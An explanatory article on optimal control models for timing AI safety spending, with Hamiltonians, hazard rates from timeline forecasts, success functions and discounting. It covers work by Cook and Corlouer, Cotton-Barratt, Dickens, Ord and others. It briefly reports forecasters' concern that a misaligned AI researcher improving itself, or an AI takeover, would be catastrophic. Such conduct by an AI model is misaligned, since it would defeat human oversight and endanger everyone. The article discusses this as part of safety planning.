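# Optimal control models for scheduling AI safety effort against an uncertain deadline

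## The scheduling problem and the vocabulary of optimal control

Optimal control models of AI safety effort are mathematical models for deciding when to use a limited supply of money, people or computing power to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The deadline in these models is the arrival of transformative AI, defined as the event after which no more safety work can be done in advance. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Money held back too long may still be unspent by then, while money spent in a rush buys less research per dollar, because ten times as many researchers do not finish in a tenth of the time. Solving such a model gives a schedule with a rate of spending for each future date, to be followed until transformative AI arrives.

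Optimal control is the study of how best to steer a system over time. The Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated its central theorem in 1956 and first applied it to the speed of a rocket. Economists later used it to study saving and investment. These closely resemble the problem of scheduling safety effort, because money a household spends today cannot be spent or earn interest tomorrow.

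In AI safety, the question began with a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave reasons, without equations, why some kinds of work are worth more early and others late. He suggested that quantitative models might bring large gains. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared work aimed at AI arriving soon with work aimed at AI arriving later by multiplying a few estimated ratios. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treated the whole spending path as a control problem and solved it by computer (AGI is artificial general intelligence, their version of transformative AI). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models the takeoff itself, a period of months in which AI speeds up its own development and danger is present throughout. In Gan's model,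 a laboratory divides its computing power under rules set by a regulator.

### Who would use a schedule

The simplest case is a single funder. Cook and Corlouer suppose that this funder controls all the money a community has earmarked for AI risk and decides how much to pay out each year. Unspent money earns a return, so the funder has a reason to wait.

A researcher's time cannot be saved for later, but researchers can recruit and train others. Ord therefore expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building up the field towards specialist technical work. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the same question, recommends that a community keep a mix of work for near and distant horizons.

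A laboratory's scarce resource is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that run them. The laboratory in Gan's model divides its compute at every moment among paying customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. It can't save unused compute for later, but its total compute grows. In Gan's scenario the total doubles every six months, so if the laboratory waits a year, it can run the same amount of research with a quarter of the share it would need today.

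A regulator does no research and sets limits on what laboratories do. Like the funder, Gan's regulator does not know the deadline, but its problem is harder in one respect because it must also commit to a rule before anyone knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### States, controls and laws of motion

*State variables* are the quantities that together summarize what matters about the past for planning. A funder planning from today needs to know how much money remains and how much safety research exists, but not how they reached those levels. The usual state variables in this literature are money, the number of researchers in the field and accumulated research. Decisions change these variables only over time, through what people do.

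The *control variable* is the quantity the planner sets freely at each date. Here it is effort, the money or labour going into safety work per year. A *law of motion* gives the rate at which a state variable changes, based on the current states and control. For example, an endowment grows by its interest and shrinks by this year's grants. The same vocabulary fits takeoff models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on Gan's model with three quantities that change over time: compute, capability and safety knowledge. The laboratory's control is how it divides the compute.

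The *objective* is the single number the planner wants to maximize. For a safety funder, the natural choice is the probability that the arrival of transformative AI goes well.

### The basic model

Cook and Corlouer's full model has around forty adjustable inputs. Switching most of them off leaves a model small enough to write on three lines, and with their discount factor kept in it reads:

M' = rM − x

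R' = x^η

maximise ∫ f(t) e^(−dt) Q(R(t)) dt, over all dates t from now onward

The prime marks a rate of change per year. Both x and M must stay at or above zero, so the funder cannot take money back from research or borrow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | Effort: money spent on safety research per year at time t | The planner chooses it |
| M(t) | Money: what is left to spend | An estimate for today; the schedule determines the rest |
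| R(t) | Progress: accumulated safety research | An estimate for today, in units with no natural scale |
| r | Return on waiting: yearly growth rate of unspent money | Past returns, and a judgement about future ones |
| η | Parallelization exponent, between 0 and 1 | Judgement |
| f(t) | Arrival density: probability per year that transformative AI arrives at time t | Forecasts, which are judgements |
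| d | Discount rate: how fast a later success loses weight | Judgement |
| Q(R) | Success function: probability that arrival goes well, given progress R | Judgement |

The right-hand column deserves as much attention as the equations. Cook, who supplied the numbers for the 2022 model, reported thinking about each one for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

The exponent η determines how much crowding reduces the return on spending. With η = 1, doubling a year's spending doubles that year's progress. Cook guessed that η is 0.3 for research, in which case doubling a year's spending raises that year's progress by only 23 percent. The lower η is, the more a planner loses by squeezing work into a short time.

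The objective is an integral over the possible arrival dates of transformative AI. If AI arrives at date t, the funder has by then accumulated progress R(t), and the chance of a good outcome is Q(R(t)). The integral weights this chance by f(t), the probability of arrival at t, and by e^(−dt), which discounts later dates. One reason to discount them is that a pandemic or a war might ruin everything before AI arrives. If such a catastrophe has a constant yearly chance d, then e^(−dt) is the probability that none has struck by time t, and the whole integral is the probability that AI arrives in a world still able to benefit from it and goes well. Cook and Corlouer set d at 2 percent, so a success in 2100 counted for 21 percent as much as a success in 2022.

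This form makes some strong assumptions. Money left over when the technology arrives is worth nothing. Spending does not affect f, so safety work neither hastens nor delays the technology. All progress comes from the funder's own money, and Cook and Corlouer expected the omission of other sources of progress to be the biggest weakness of their model.

Ordinary calculus finds the best value of one number, but the unknown in the basic model is a function, the path of x over time, and the best choice at one time depends on the choices at other times. A monthly plan for thirty years contains 360 spending decisions. A dollar spent in the fifth month is unavailable in every later month, along with the interest it would have earned, and the research it pays for counts at every possible arrival date after that. The planner therefore cannot settle the fifth month's spending without considering the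 355 months that follow.

### A certain deadline in four years

In the simplest case, everyone knows that AI will arrive in exactly four years. The funder has four units of money and earns no interest, and each year's progress is the square root of that year's spending (η = ½). These figures are invented for illustration.

Spending one unit in each of four years gives 4 units of progress. Spending all four units in one year gives √4 = 2, half as much, and spending two units in each of two years gives about 2.83. Spreading the money out gives more progress because each further unit spent within a year adds less than the one before. The first adds 1 unit of progress, the second 0.41, the third 0.32 and the fourth 0.27. Moving a little money from a year with more to a year with less therefore increases total progress, until every year has the same amount.

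The loss from rushing depends on η. At η = 1, every schedule yields 4. At Cook's value of 0.3, the even split still yields 4, while the one-year rush yields about 1.5.

An uncertain deadline shifts the best schedule towards earlier work. Suppose the funder has the same four units and maximises expected progress at arrival, but AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of year one or the end of year four. The even split now yields 1 unit of progress if arrival is early and 4 if it is late, an average of 2.5. The best schedule spends about 2.29 units in the first year and 0.57 in each of the other three, for an average of about 2.65. It favours the first year because work done then counts in either case, while later work counts only if arrival is late. Spending everything in year one would be worse than the even split, since it yields 2 in both cases.

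### The costate and the Hamiltonian

A planner can find the best schedule by hand when there are two possible dates, but with a continuous range of dates, the planner needs a way to judge today's spending without working out every future consequence. Texas A&M University's *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2023), a set of lecture notes on a classic article for economists, explains the method step by step. The planner divides the remaining time into a short interval, such as the coming month, and everything after it, and assumes that they will act as well as possible in the later part. The coming month then matters only for what it yields directly and what stocks it leaves behind.

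To weigh the stocks against each other, the planner needs to know what each is worth. The *costate* of a state variable, also called its shadow value, is the amount by which the objective would rise if one more unit of that variable were available at time t. The basic model has two costates. The costate of money, v_M(t), is how much an extra million dollars at time t would add to the probability of a good outcome. The costate of progress, v_R(t), is how much an extra unit of finished research at time t would add. The planner can find these values only by solving the problem.

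The *Hamiltonian* is the total contribution of one instant, with changes in the stocks valued at their shadow prices. For the basic model it is

ℋ = f(t) e^(−dt) Q(R) + v_M (rM − x) + v_R x^η

The first term covers the possibility that AI arrives at this very moment. The second is the change in the bank balance at the shadow price of money, and the third is new research at the shadow price of progress. Effort x appears twice, as a drain on money and as a source of research. Pontryagin's theorem states that along a best schedule x must make ℋ as large as possible at every date. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

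v_R η x^(η−1) = v_M

The left side is the value the last dollar of effort adds through research, and the right side is the value of that dollar if saved. When the left side is larger, the funder should spend more. Crowding lowers the left side as spending rises, until the two sides are equal.

The prices themselves change over time, by rules that come from the same division of the future in two:

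v_M' = −r v_M

v_R' = −f(t) e^(−dt) dQ/dR

The first equation holds while money remains. A dollar that arrives a year later has missed a year of interest, so its shadow value is lower by that much. In the second equation, the shadow value of research falls at a rate equal to the chance of arrival at each moment times the difference the extra research would make then. This is because research finished today is available for every arrival date from now on, while the same research finished next year would miss any arrival in between. A machine in the lecture notes loses value in the same way, as the output it could still produce turns into output it has already produced. Cook and Corlouer's original text prints the two conditions without the minus signs, but the lecture notes derive them with the sign shown here.

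Both four-year examples are consistent with these rules. If arrival before year four is impossible, v_R stays constant until then. With no interest, v_M is constant too, so the spending condition requires x to be the same every year. If the objective is total progress, the shadow value of money is ½, and a fifth unit of money would raise progress from 4 to 4.47, close to half a unit. In the example with two possible dates, v_R is 1 during the first year and drops to ½ once the early date has passed. With η = ½, halving v_R cuts the best effort to a quarter, from 2.29 to 0.57.

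The general case is awkward to solve because the planner knows the money and progress at the start, but the shadow prices are known only at the end, when the money should have run out and further research is worth nothing. Cook and Corlouer used a standard numerical routine for problems of this kind. The optimality conditions also identify candidate schedules but don't prove that any of them is best. A proof requires diminishing returns throughout, and an S-shaped success function, such as the one Cook and Corlouer chose, has increasing returns over its lower part. They added a further search to avoid schedules that are better only than similar ones, and warned that the program does not always find the best schedule.

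## Turning an AI timeline forecast into a hazard rate

The basic model needs an arrival density f(t) for every future date, but forecasters rarely publish one. Most give a median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and perhaps one more date. The planner has to choose the rest of the distribution, and distributions that roughly match the same published dates can differ several-fold in the probability they give to arrival in the next two years.

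### From a median to a yearly rate

The survival probability G(t) starts at 1 and falls as possible arrival dates go by. The arrival hazard divides the density by it:

h(t) = f(t) / G(t)

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent to arrival before 2040 and 2 percent to arrival during 2040. Seen from today, the density in 2040 is 2 percent a year. Someone who reaches 2040 without an arrival faces a hazard of 4 percent, because half of the possible futures have dropped out. To go from the hazard back to the other two quantities, the planner adds up the hazard from now until t:

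G(t) = exp(−∫ h(s) ds), and f(t) = h(t) G(t)

If the hazard is constant, G(t) is e^(−ht). At the median m it equals one half, which gives

h = ln 2 / m ≈ 0.693 / m

A median five years away implies a hazard of about 13.9 percent a year, and a median 24 years away implies about 2.9 percent. These rates are not quite probabilities, since at a rate of 13.9 percent the chance of arrival within a year is 12.9 percent. A rate can exceed 100 percent a year, which means the average wait is shorter than a year.

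When a forecaster gives probabilities for several dates, the average hazard between dates a and b is ln(G(a)/G(b)) / (b − a). Ord's *Broad Timelines* breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo put 28 percent on the current US presidential term, 35 percent on the next, 13 percent on the one after that and 24 percent on everything later. With about three years of the current term left, the formula gives average hazards of 11, 17 and 11 percent a year for the three terms. He also put about 10 percent on dates more than 25 years away, so the average hazard between the end of the third term and the 25-year mark is about 6 percent a year.

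### Four curves with the same median

In the middle case of Cook and Corlouer's model, the probability of AGI is 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060. The table compares four curves with a median of 2040, measuring time from 2022. Its figures are illustrative and calculated from the formulas above. Only the log-normal curve also matches the 75 percent probability by 2060.

| Shape of the hazard | 2023 | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | Chance of arrival by 2024 | Chance of arrival by 2060 |
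|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 77% |
| Rising in a straight line from zero | 0.4% | 3.4% | 7.7% | 16.3% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Rising, then falling (log-normal) | 1.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 75% |
| Constant if AGI ever comes, with 20% on "never" | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 70% |

A rising hazard suits a technology that still lacks several ingredients, because arrival is close to impossible next month and becomes likelier as those ingredients are developed. If the hazard keeps rising, though, late arrival becomes very unlikely. The linear hazard leaves only a 5 percent probability of arrival after 2060, whereas Cook and Corlouer wanted 25 percent.

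The hazard rate can fall in later years because progress may slow. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, told a reader that the long right tail of its forecasts comes partly from slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years. Uncertainty about the difficulty of the problem also lowers the hazard rate over time. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, it is probably harder to build than the optimists thought, so the chance of it arriving in 2046 should be lower.

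Putting probability on "never" pulls the hazard towards zero, because each year without arrival makes "never" more likely. In the basic model, however, adding "never" to an existing forecast doesn't change the best schedule. Putting 20 percent on "never" and scaling down the rest of the forecast to fit multiplies f by 0.8 at every date, and so multiplies the objective by 0.8 for every schedule. The discount rate d may already cover wars and pandemics that would prevent AI from arriving, so including them in "never" could count them twice.

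### The log-normal in the first few years

A log-normal curve is a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the waiting time. Cook and Corlouer's program takes two dates with their probabilities and fits a log-normal curve through them. In the middle case, the median wait is 18 years and the 75 percent point is 38 years. The 75 percent point on a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is ln(38/18) / 0.674, or about 1.11. A wait of two years then lies ln(18/2) / 1.11, or 1.98 standard deviations, below the middle, which gives a 2.4 percent probability that the wait is two years or less.

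The constant hazard gives 7.4 percent for the same two years, three times the log-normal's figure, even though the two are close by 2060, at 77 percent and 75 percent. The two dates entered don't include a forecast for 2023, so the log-normal's low figure comes from the mathematics of the curve. The logarithm of a wait goes to minus infinity as the wait shrinks to zero, so a log-normal always has zero density at its starting date and very little just after it. A planner who fits a new log-normal every year moves the starting date forward each time, so the coming months always look safe.

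The case for short timelines shows the problem more clearly. The forecast for the main model is 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2030. The fitted curve gives 2.3 percent by 2024, slightly less than in the middle case even though the median is ten years earlier, because the two dates are close together and make the curve narrow. The forecast for a second model in the same work is 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040. That curve has the same median but gives 12 percent by 2024.

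In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had its quartiles for AGI at 2030, 2040 and 2072. Cook and Corlouer noted that each pair of these dates would produce a different curve. The chance of arrival within two years is 3.4, 4.5 or 7.3 percent, depending on the pair.

A forecast that puts little probability on the early years lowers early spending by itself, because being ready soon then adds little to the objective. In Cook and Corlouer's second model, a community builds up people, skills and trust and later spends them on direct work. They wrote that a forecast with some weight on the next few years would "inevitably imply a higher initial spending rate" in this model, though they expected the schedule to look similar in the long run.

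A planner can fix this by asking the forecaster for a third number, the chance of arrival within two years. If the forecaster can't give one, the planner can average the log-normal with the constant-hazard curve. This keeps the median at 2040 and raises the chance of arrival by 2024 to 4.9 percent.

### Which event is the deadline

Forecasting questions are about milestones, but the deadline in the model is the last moment at which safety work done in advance can still be added. A planner has to judge which milestone comes nearest to that moment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events people might be counting down to, including the arrival of a system with a given ability, the date when AI takes over AI research and humans are "functionally out of the loop", and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

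Ord chooses the point at which AI brings civilisational change, for example by becoming able to take over if its goals were wrong or by doubling the rate of technological progress. He chooses it because people would want most of their plans to pay off before then, since the upheaval would probably disrupt any that pay off later.

AGI is the most common choice, but some definitions of it would put the deadline too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must be on commercial sale, outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A laboratory could have a system that meets the ability test, and hand its research over to it, well before all these conditions were met. The Metaculus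 question has a similar problem. As 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, it requires general robotic abilities, which currently lag behind other AI abilities. It is also too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't test for long independent projects or new scientific insight.

The automation of AI research is an earlier candidate for the deadline. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. If they are right, safety work has to be ready by then.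 But automated researchers could also do safety research, so the most productive period for that work might come after this deadline.

The time between the milestones is uncertain. For the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead simulated the gap between an Automated Coder, the group's term for AI that can replace a company's programmers, and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. He set a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the simulations. He also capped the gap at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. The choice of milestone can therefore move the deadline by months or by most of a decade.

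Safety results also take time to reach the systems they are meant for. If a laboratory starts using a result L years after it is finished, work done at time t helps only if arrival comes after t + L, so the planner should replace G(t) with G(t + L). For illustration, with a constant hazard of 13.9 percent a year and a one-year lag, there is a 12.9 percent chance that even work finished today is too late, and the hazard stays at 13.9 percent after that. With a two-year lag, Cook and Corlouer's middle case has a 2.4 percent chance of being too late at the outset, and its hazard starts at 2.6 percent a year instead of zero. Counting the lag therefore also corrects some of the log-normal's understatement of early risk.

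### What forecasters said in 2026

The 2026 forecasts are for different events and assume different conditions. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from the published probabilities.

| Forecast | Event | Published probabilities | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | 38–92% until 2028 |
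| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project, August | Automated Coder, if progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 27%, then 14% |
| Metaculus, February, as given by 80,000 Hours | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | About 10% throughout |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years | 3.5%, then 6.5%, then 1.8% |
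| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI, as judged by a majority of its panel | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 | 1.7%, 2.6%, 2.7%, then 2.0% |

The last row needs a calculation because the institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median answers gave an 80 percent chance that it does and, if so, a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these last three chances by 0.8 gives the figures in the table and moves the overall median from 2050 to about 2057. The result is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

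The forecasts at the top of the table are conditional too, because they assume no deliberate slowdown. A planner who thinks governments or companies might slow AI down should lower them. For example, a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that rules out arrival before 2028 reduces the probability of arrival by then from 35–65 percent to 26–49 percent.

These forecasts also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August he gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive during 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused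 about 80 percent of the acceleration. In Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up that large by then had a probability of less than 4 percent. Metaculus's 25 and 50 percent dates had instead each moved two years later in the year to February 2026.

Commentators disagree about whether to follow the November update. Mowshowitz, who had long thought others were too slow to update, put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, the company METR's estimate is about, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. The recent record favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI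 progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is reason to distrust the slowest rows of the table for the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about the 2040s.

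Ord advises holding a broad distribution instead of trying to pick the correct forecast, and suggests a mixture of several experts' forecasts as a reasonable start. To find the mixture's hazard rate, a planner averages the forecasts' densities and their survival probabilities, then divides the average density by the average survival probability. Suppose two forecasts have equal weight and constant hazards, with medians five and 24 years away. Their mixture has a median of about ten years. Its hazard starts at 8.4 percent a year and falls to 5.6 percent after ten years, because each year without arrival shifts weight away from the shorter forecast. Averaging the two hazards directly would fix the rate at 8.4 percent, so in 2046 the planner would still put the median arrival about eight years away.

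## What the schedule should maximise

A forecast gives the chance of each arrival date. It leaves open how much it is worth for AI to arrive on that date with a given amount of safety research done. The basic model covers this with the success function Q(R) and the discount factor e^(−dt). A fuller objective has two more terms:

maximise ∫ f(t) e^(−dt) W(t) Q(R(t)) L(M(t)) dt

W(t) is the value of the future if AI arrives at time t and goes well. L(M) is the value of having money M left at that moment. The basic model sets both to 1, so apart from discounting, a good outcome in 2027 with no money left counts the same as a good outcome in 2045 with billions unspent.

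### Three success functions

Choosing a success function means stating a belief about how hard the problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a post for the Global Priorities Project, assumes that solving a problem takes D units of resources and that spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success after R units is the probability that D is R or less.

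A linear function implies that every difficulty up to some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is 25 units, each unit of progress adds 4 percentage points to the probability of success. The earlier example with two possible arrival dates used a linear objective, because it maximised expected progress.

A logarithmic function suits a planner who doesn't know even the order of magnitude. The post's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulties, such as 10 to 100 units, holds more than 30 percent of the probability. If each doubling of difficulty between a and b is equally likely to contain D, then

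Q(R) = ln(R/a) / ln(b/a)

With a range from 1 to 10,000 units, every doubling of progress adds 7.5 points. The eleventh unit adds 1 point and the hundred-and-first adds 0.1. The function fits badly if the problem includes a known amount of routine work, because no success is possible until that work is done.

Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped function with a centre c and a steepness k:

Q(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R − c)))

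With c = 10 and k = 1, 5 units of progress give a 0.7 percent chance of success, 10 units give 50 percent, 12 give 88 percent and 15 give 99.3 percent. Under this curve, the difficulty has about a 90 percent chance of being between 7 and 13 units, so a planner who uses it is assuming that the difficulty is known to within a factor of two.

Users of Cook and Corlouer's tool enter the curve's steepness and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. These two numbers determine how far the middle of the curve is from today's level. The middle is about 5 units beyond today's level in their easy case (25 percent chance, steepness 0.2), 22 in the medium case (10 percent, 0.1) and 64 in the hard case (4 percent, 0.05).

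### Betting on late arrival

Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of arriving early and a 10 percent chance of arriving late. A planner expects to have 5 units of progress by the early date and 10 by the late one, and has a little money to spare. Spending it now buys one more unit by the early date, which also counts if AI arrives late. Investing it first buys two more units, but only by the late date.

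The table gives the gain in the chance of success, in percentage points, from spending now and from holding back, including for planners with half and twice as much progress. At Cook's exponent of 0.3, ten times the money buys about twice the progress. All the figures are illustrative.

| Progress by the early and late dates | Linear | Logarithmic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 5 units (a tenth of the money) | 4.0 now, 0.8 later | 3.5 now, 0.4 later | 0.2 now, 0.4 later |
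| 5 and 10 units | 4.0 now, 0.8 later | 1.9 now, 0.2 later | 3.3 now, 3.8 later |
| 10 and 20 units (ten times the money) | 4.0 now, 0.8 later | 1.0 now, 0.1 later | 20.8 now, almost 0 later |

Under the S-curve, the planner in the middle row does better by delaying some spending, even though early arrival is nine times as likely. Spending now would give it 6 units instead of 5 if AI comes early, which barely improves the odds, while delaying gives it 12 units instead of 10 if AI comes late, which raises them by 38 points. The richer planner reaches the steep part of the curve by the early date, so it should spend now.

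Wealth does not change the choice under the other two functions. Spending now is always five times as good as holding back under the linear function, and about nine times as good under the logarithmic one. Wealth matters under the S-curve because research starts to bring benefits at around 10 units of progress, and a planner's wealth determines when they reach that level. The other two functions have no such threshold.

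Cook and Corlouer found the same dependence in their full model. They put the money committed to AI risk at $4 billion. With ten times that amount, the best schedule spends at a much higher rate. With a tenth of it, the best schedule saves to reach the steep part later. The discounted chance of success is 0.09 with a tenth of the money, 0.32 with $4 billion and 0.67 with ten times as much. They add that the effect of wealth on the schedule is sensitive to how much research and influence already exist, where influence means control over how AGI is developed, through personal connections or policy.

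For a planner who expects AGI soon, Cook and Corlouer's model only occasionally favours betting on late arrival. It does so only when success is unlikely now but rises steeply at a level of preparedness achievable within a few decades, the discount rate is low, and influence either doesn't become much more expensive over time or doesn't matter much. In their example, the median arrival is 2030, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is 0.1 percent, and the steepness is 0.1. Those inputs put 90 percent probability on a difficulty between about 40 and 98 units beyond today's level. The planner must therefore be fairly sure both that the problem is hard and that it isn't much harder than that. If no affordable amount of spending would get the planner off the flat lower part of the success curve, Cook and Corlouer recommend a steadier rate of spending.

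### Betting on early arrival

A very high discount rate makes betting on early arrival the best schedule in Cook and Corlouer's model, because late successes then count for almost nothing. The bet can also be best even with a median arrival of 2050, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or quickly becomes expensive. A planner should then buy influence now. Cook and Corlouer want more work on this case because the bet can only be made now.

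The logarithmic function gives another reason to favour early arrival. It makes the value of an extra unit of work proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done on the problem before the deadline. An early deadline leaves less time for other people to contribute, so x is smaller and each extra unit is worth more. Cotton-Barratt used this to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, with estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that it would receive a tenth of the total resources that late arrival would. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable.

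His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total by 1 percent today keeps it 1 percent higher until the deadline. Crowding then no longer counts against the later problem, because the extra work grows in proportion to the total. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has received so far, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work aimed at late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The five estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, so choosing a different estimate could reverse the first model's result.

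### What a discount rate stands for

Cook and Corlouer use a central discount rate of 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 5 percent. At 0.5 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that a war, a pandemic or something similar makes the work useless within a decade. At 2 percent the chance is 18 percent, and at 5 percent it is 39 percent. The highest rate also implies a 59 percent chance that safety work becomes irrelevant between 2022 and 2040, which is hard to believe if the rate covers only such events.

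The discount rate is easier to believe if it also covers other people solving the problem, which Cook and Corlouer allow as a rough approximation. A solution from elsewhere would be good and a pandemic bad, but either would stop the planner's own research from making a difference, so they are equivalent for scheduling. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge a flaw in the approximation: a constant yearly rate means that the solution arrives as a surprise, when in practice a planner would see other groups getting closer and could adjust. A higher discount rate raises present spending whether or not it covers solutions from elsewhere.

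### How much each arrival date should count

Two successes may differ in value even if both avoid disaster. In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. This second factor, the term W(t) in the fuller objective, also depends on when AI arrives. They are responding to the claim that people should focus on short timelines because fewer people are working on them and the risk of takeover is higher.

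Taylor and MacAskill each estimated W for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost all resources, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values hold power, and that those people don't go wrong in reflecting on their values or in bargaining with others. Relative to a success in 2027, a success in 2035 is worth 1.3 times as much on Taylor's estimates and 1.5 times as much on MacAskill's. A success in 2045 is worth 0.7 times as much on Taylor's and the same on MacAskill's. Taylor's absolute figures are three to five times MacAskill's, but only the ratios between dates affect the best schedule.

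The 2027 figures are low mainly because a fast takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and the 2045 figures mainly because authoritarian governments, China's in particular, would have more influence by then. Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the ranking, and wrote that they could easily have put 2027 on top if they had made the estimates on a different day.

With these weights, someone should concentrate on 2027 over 2035 if they could reduce takeover risk by 29 to 54 percent more in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time. For work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk, such as preventing coups, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour long timelines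 instead, because this work helps only if there is no takeover and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late.

*Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the funder Coefficient Giving, also reweights dates, but by when important decisions happen. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put 15 percent of what he calls decision importance before 2029, 45 percent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 percent after that. The post multiplies the weight before 2029 by three and the weight after 2036 by one third, on the grounds that early work is more neglected and easier to target. This raises the pre-2029 share of the total from 15 to 44 percent. The post warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

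A planner should check what multipliers like these contain before putting them into an optimal control model. The success function already makes early work more valuable when little research exists, so a weight for neglectedness would count that effect twice. The basic model leaves out other people's work, though, so a planner has to add it either to R or to the weights.

Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics give the early arrival of AI somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone further and are betting on early arrival. One reader replied that work aimed at short timelines remains fairly useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early. If that is right, a planner who gives early dates too much weight loses less than one who gives them too little.

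### Money left after AGI arrives

In the basic model, money left over when AI arrives is worthless, so the planner loses nothing by spending the last dollar on a tiny improvement in the odds. Michael Dickens, who writes on how quickly philanthropists should give, built a model that values the remaining capital at its logarithm if AGI is friendly and at zero if it is unfriendly, because everyone dies.

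The planner in Dickens's model chooses once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Choosing by decade instead of by year keeps the number of unknowns small enough for the software. The model ignores decisions more than two centuries away and assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. The arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions.

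In Dickens's model, the best schedule spends nothing if AGI is very unlikely this decade. With a median around 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year and falls once the median date has passed. With a median 100 years away, it is zero for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. With a median only ten years away, it is 5 percent a year for the first decade and then 1 to 2 percent. The best schedule spends faster in most cases under Cook and Corlouer's model, which gives leftover money no value. The two models differ in other ways too, so an earlier version of Dickens's model gives a cleaner comparison. It also gave leftover money no value, and its best schedules spent a much larger share of capital each decade, in some cases everything at once. Shorter timelines still led to faster spending in that version.

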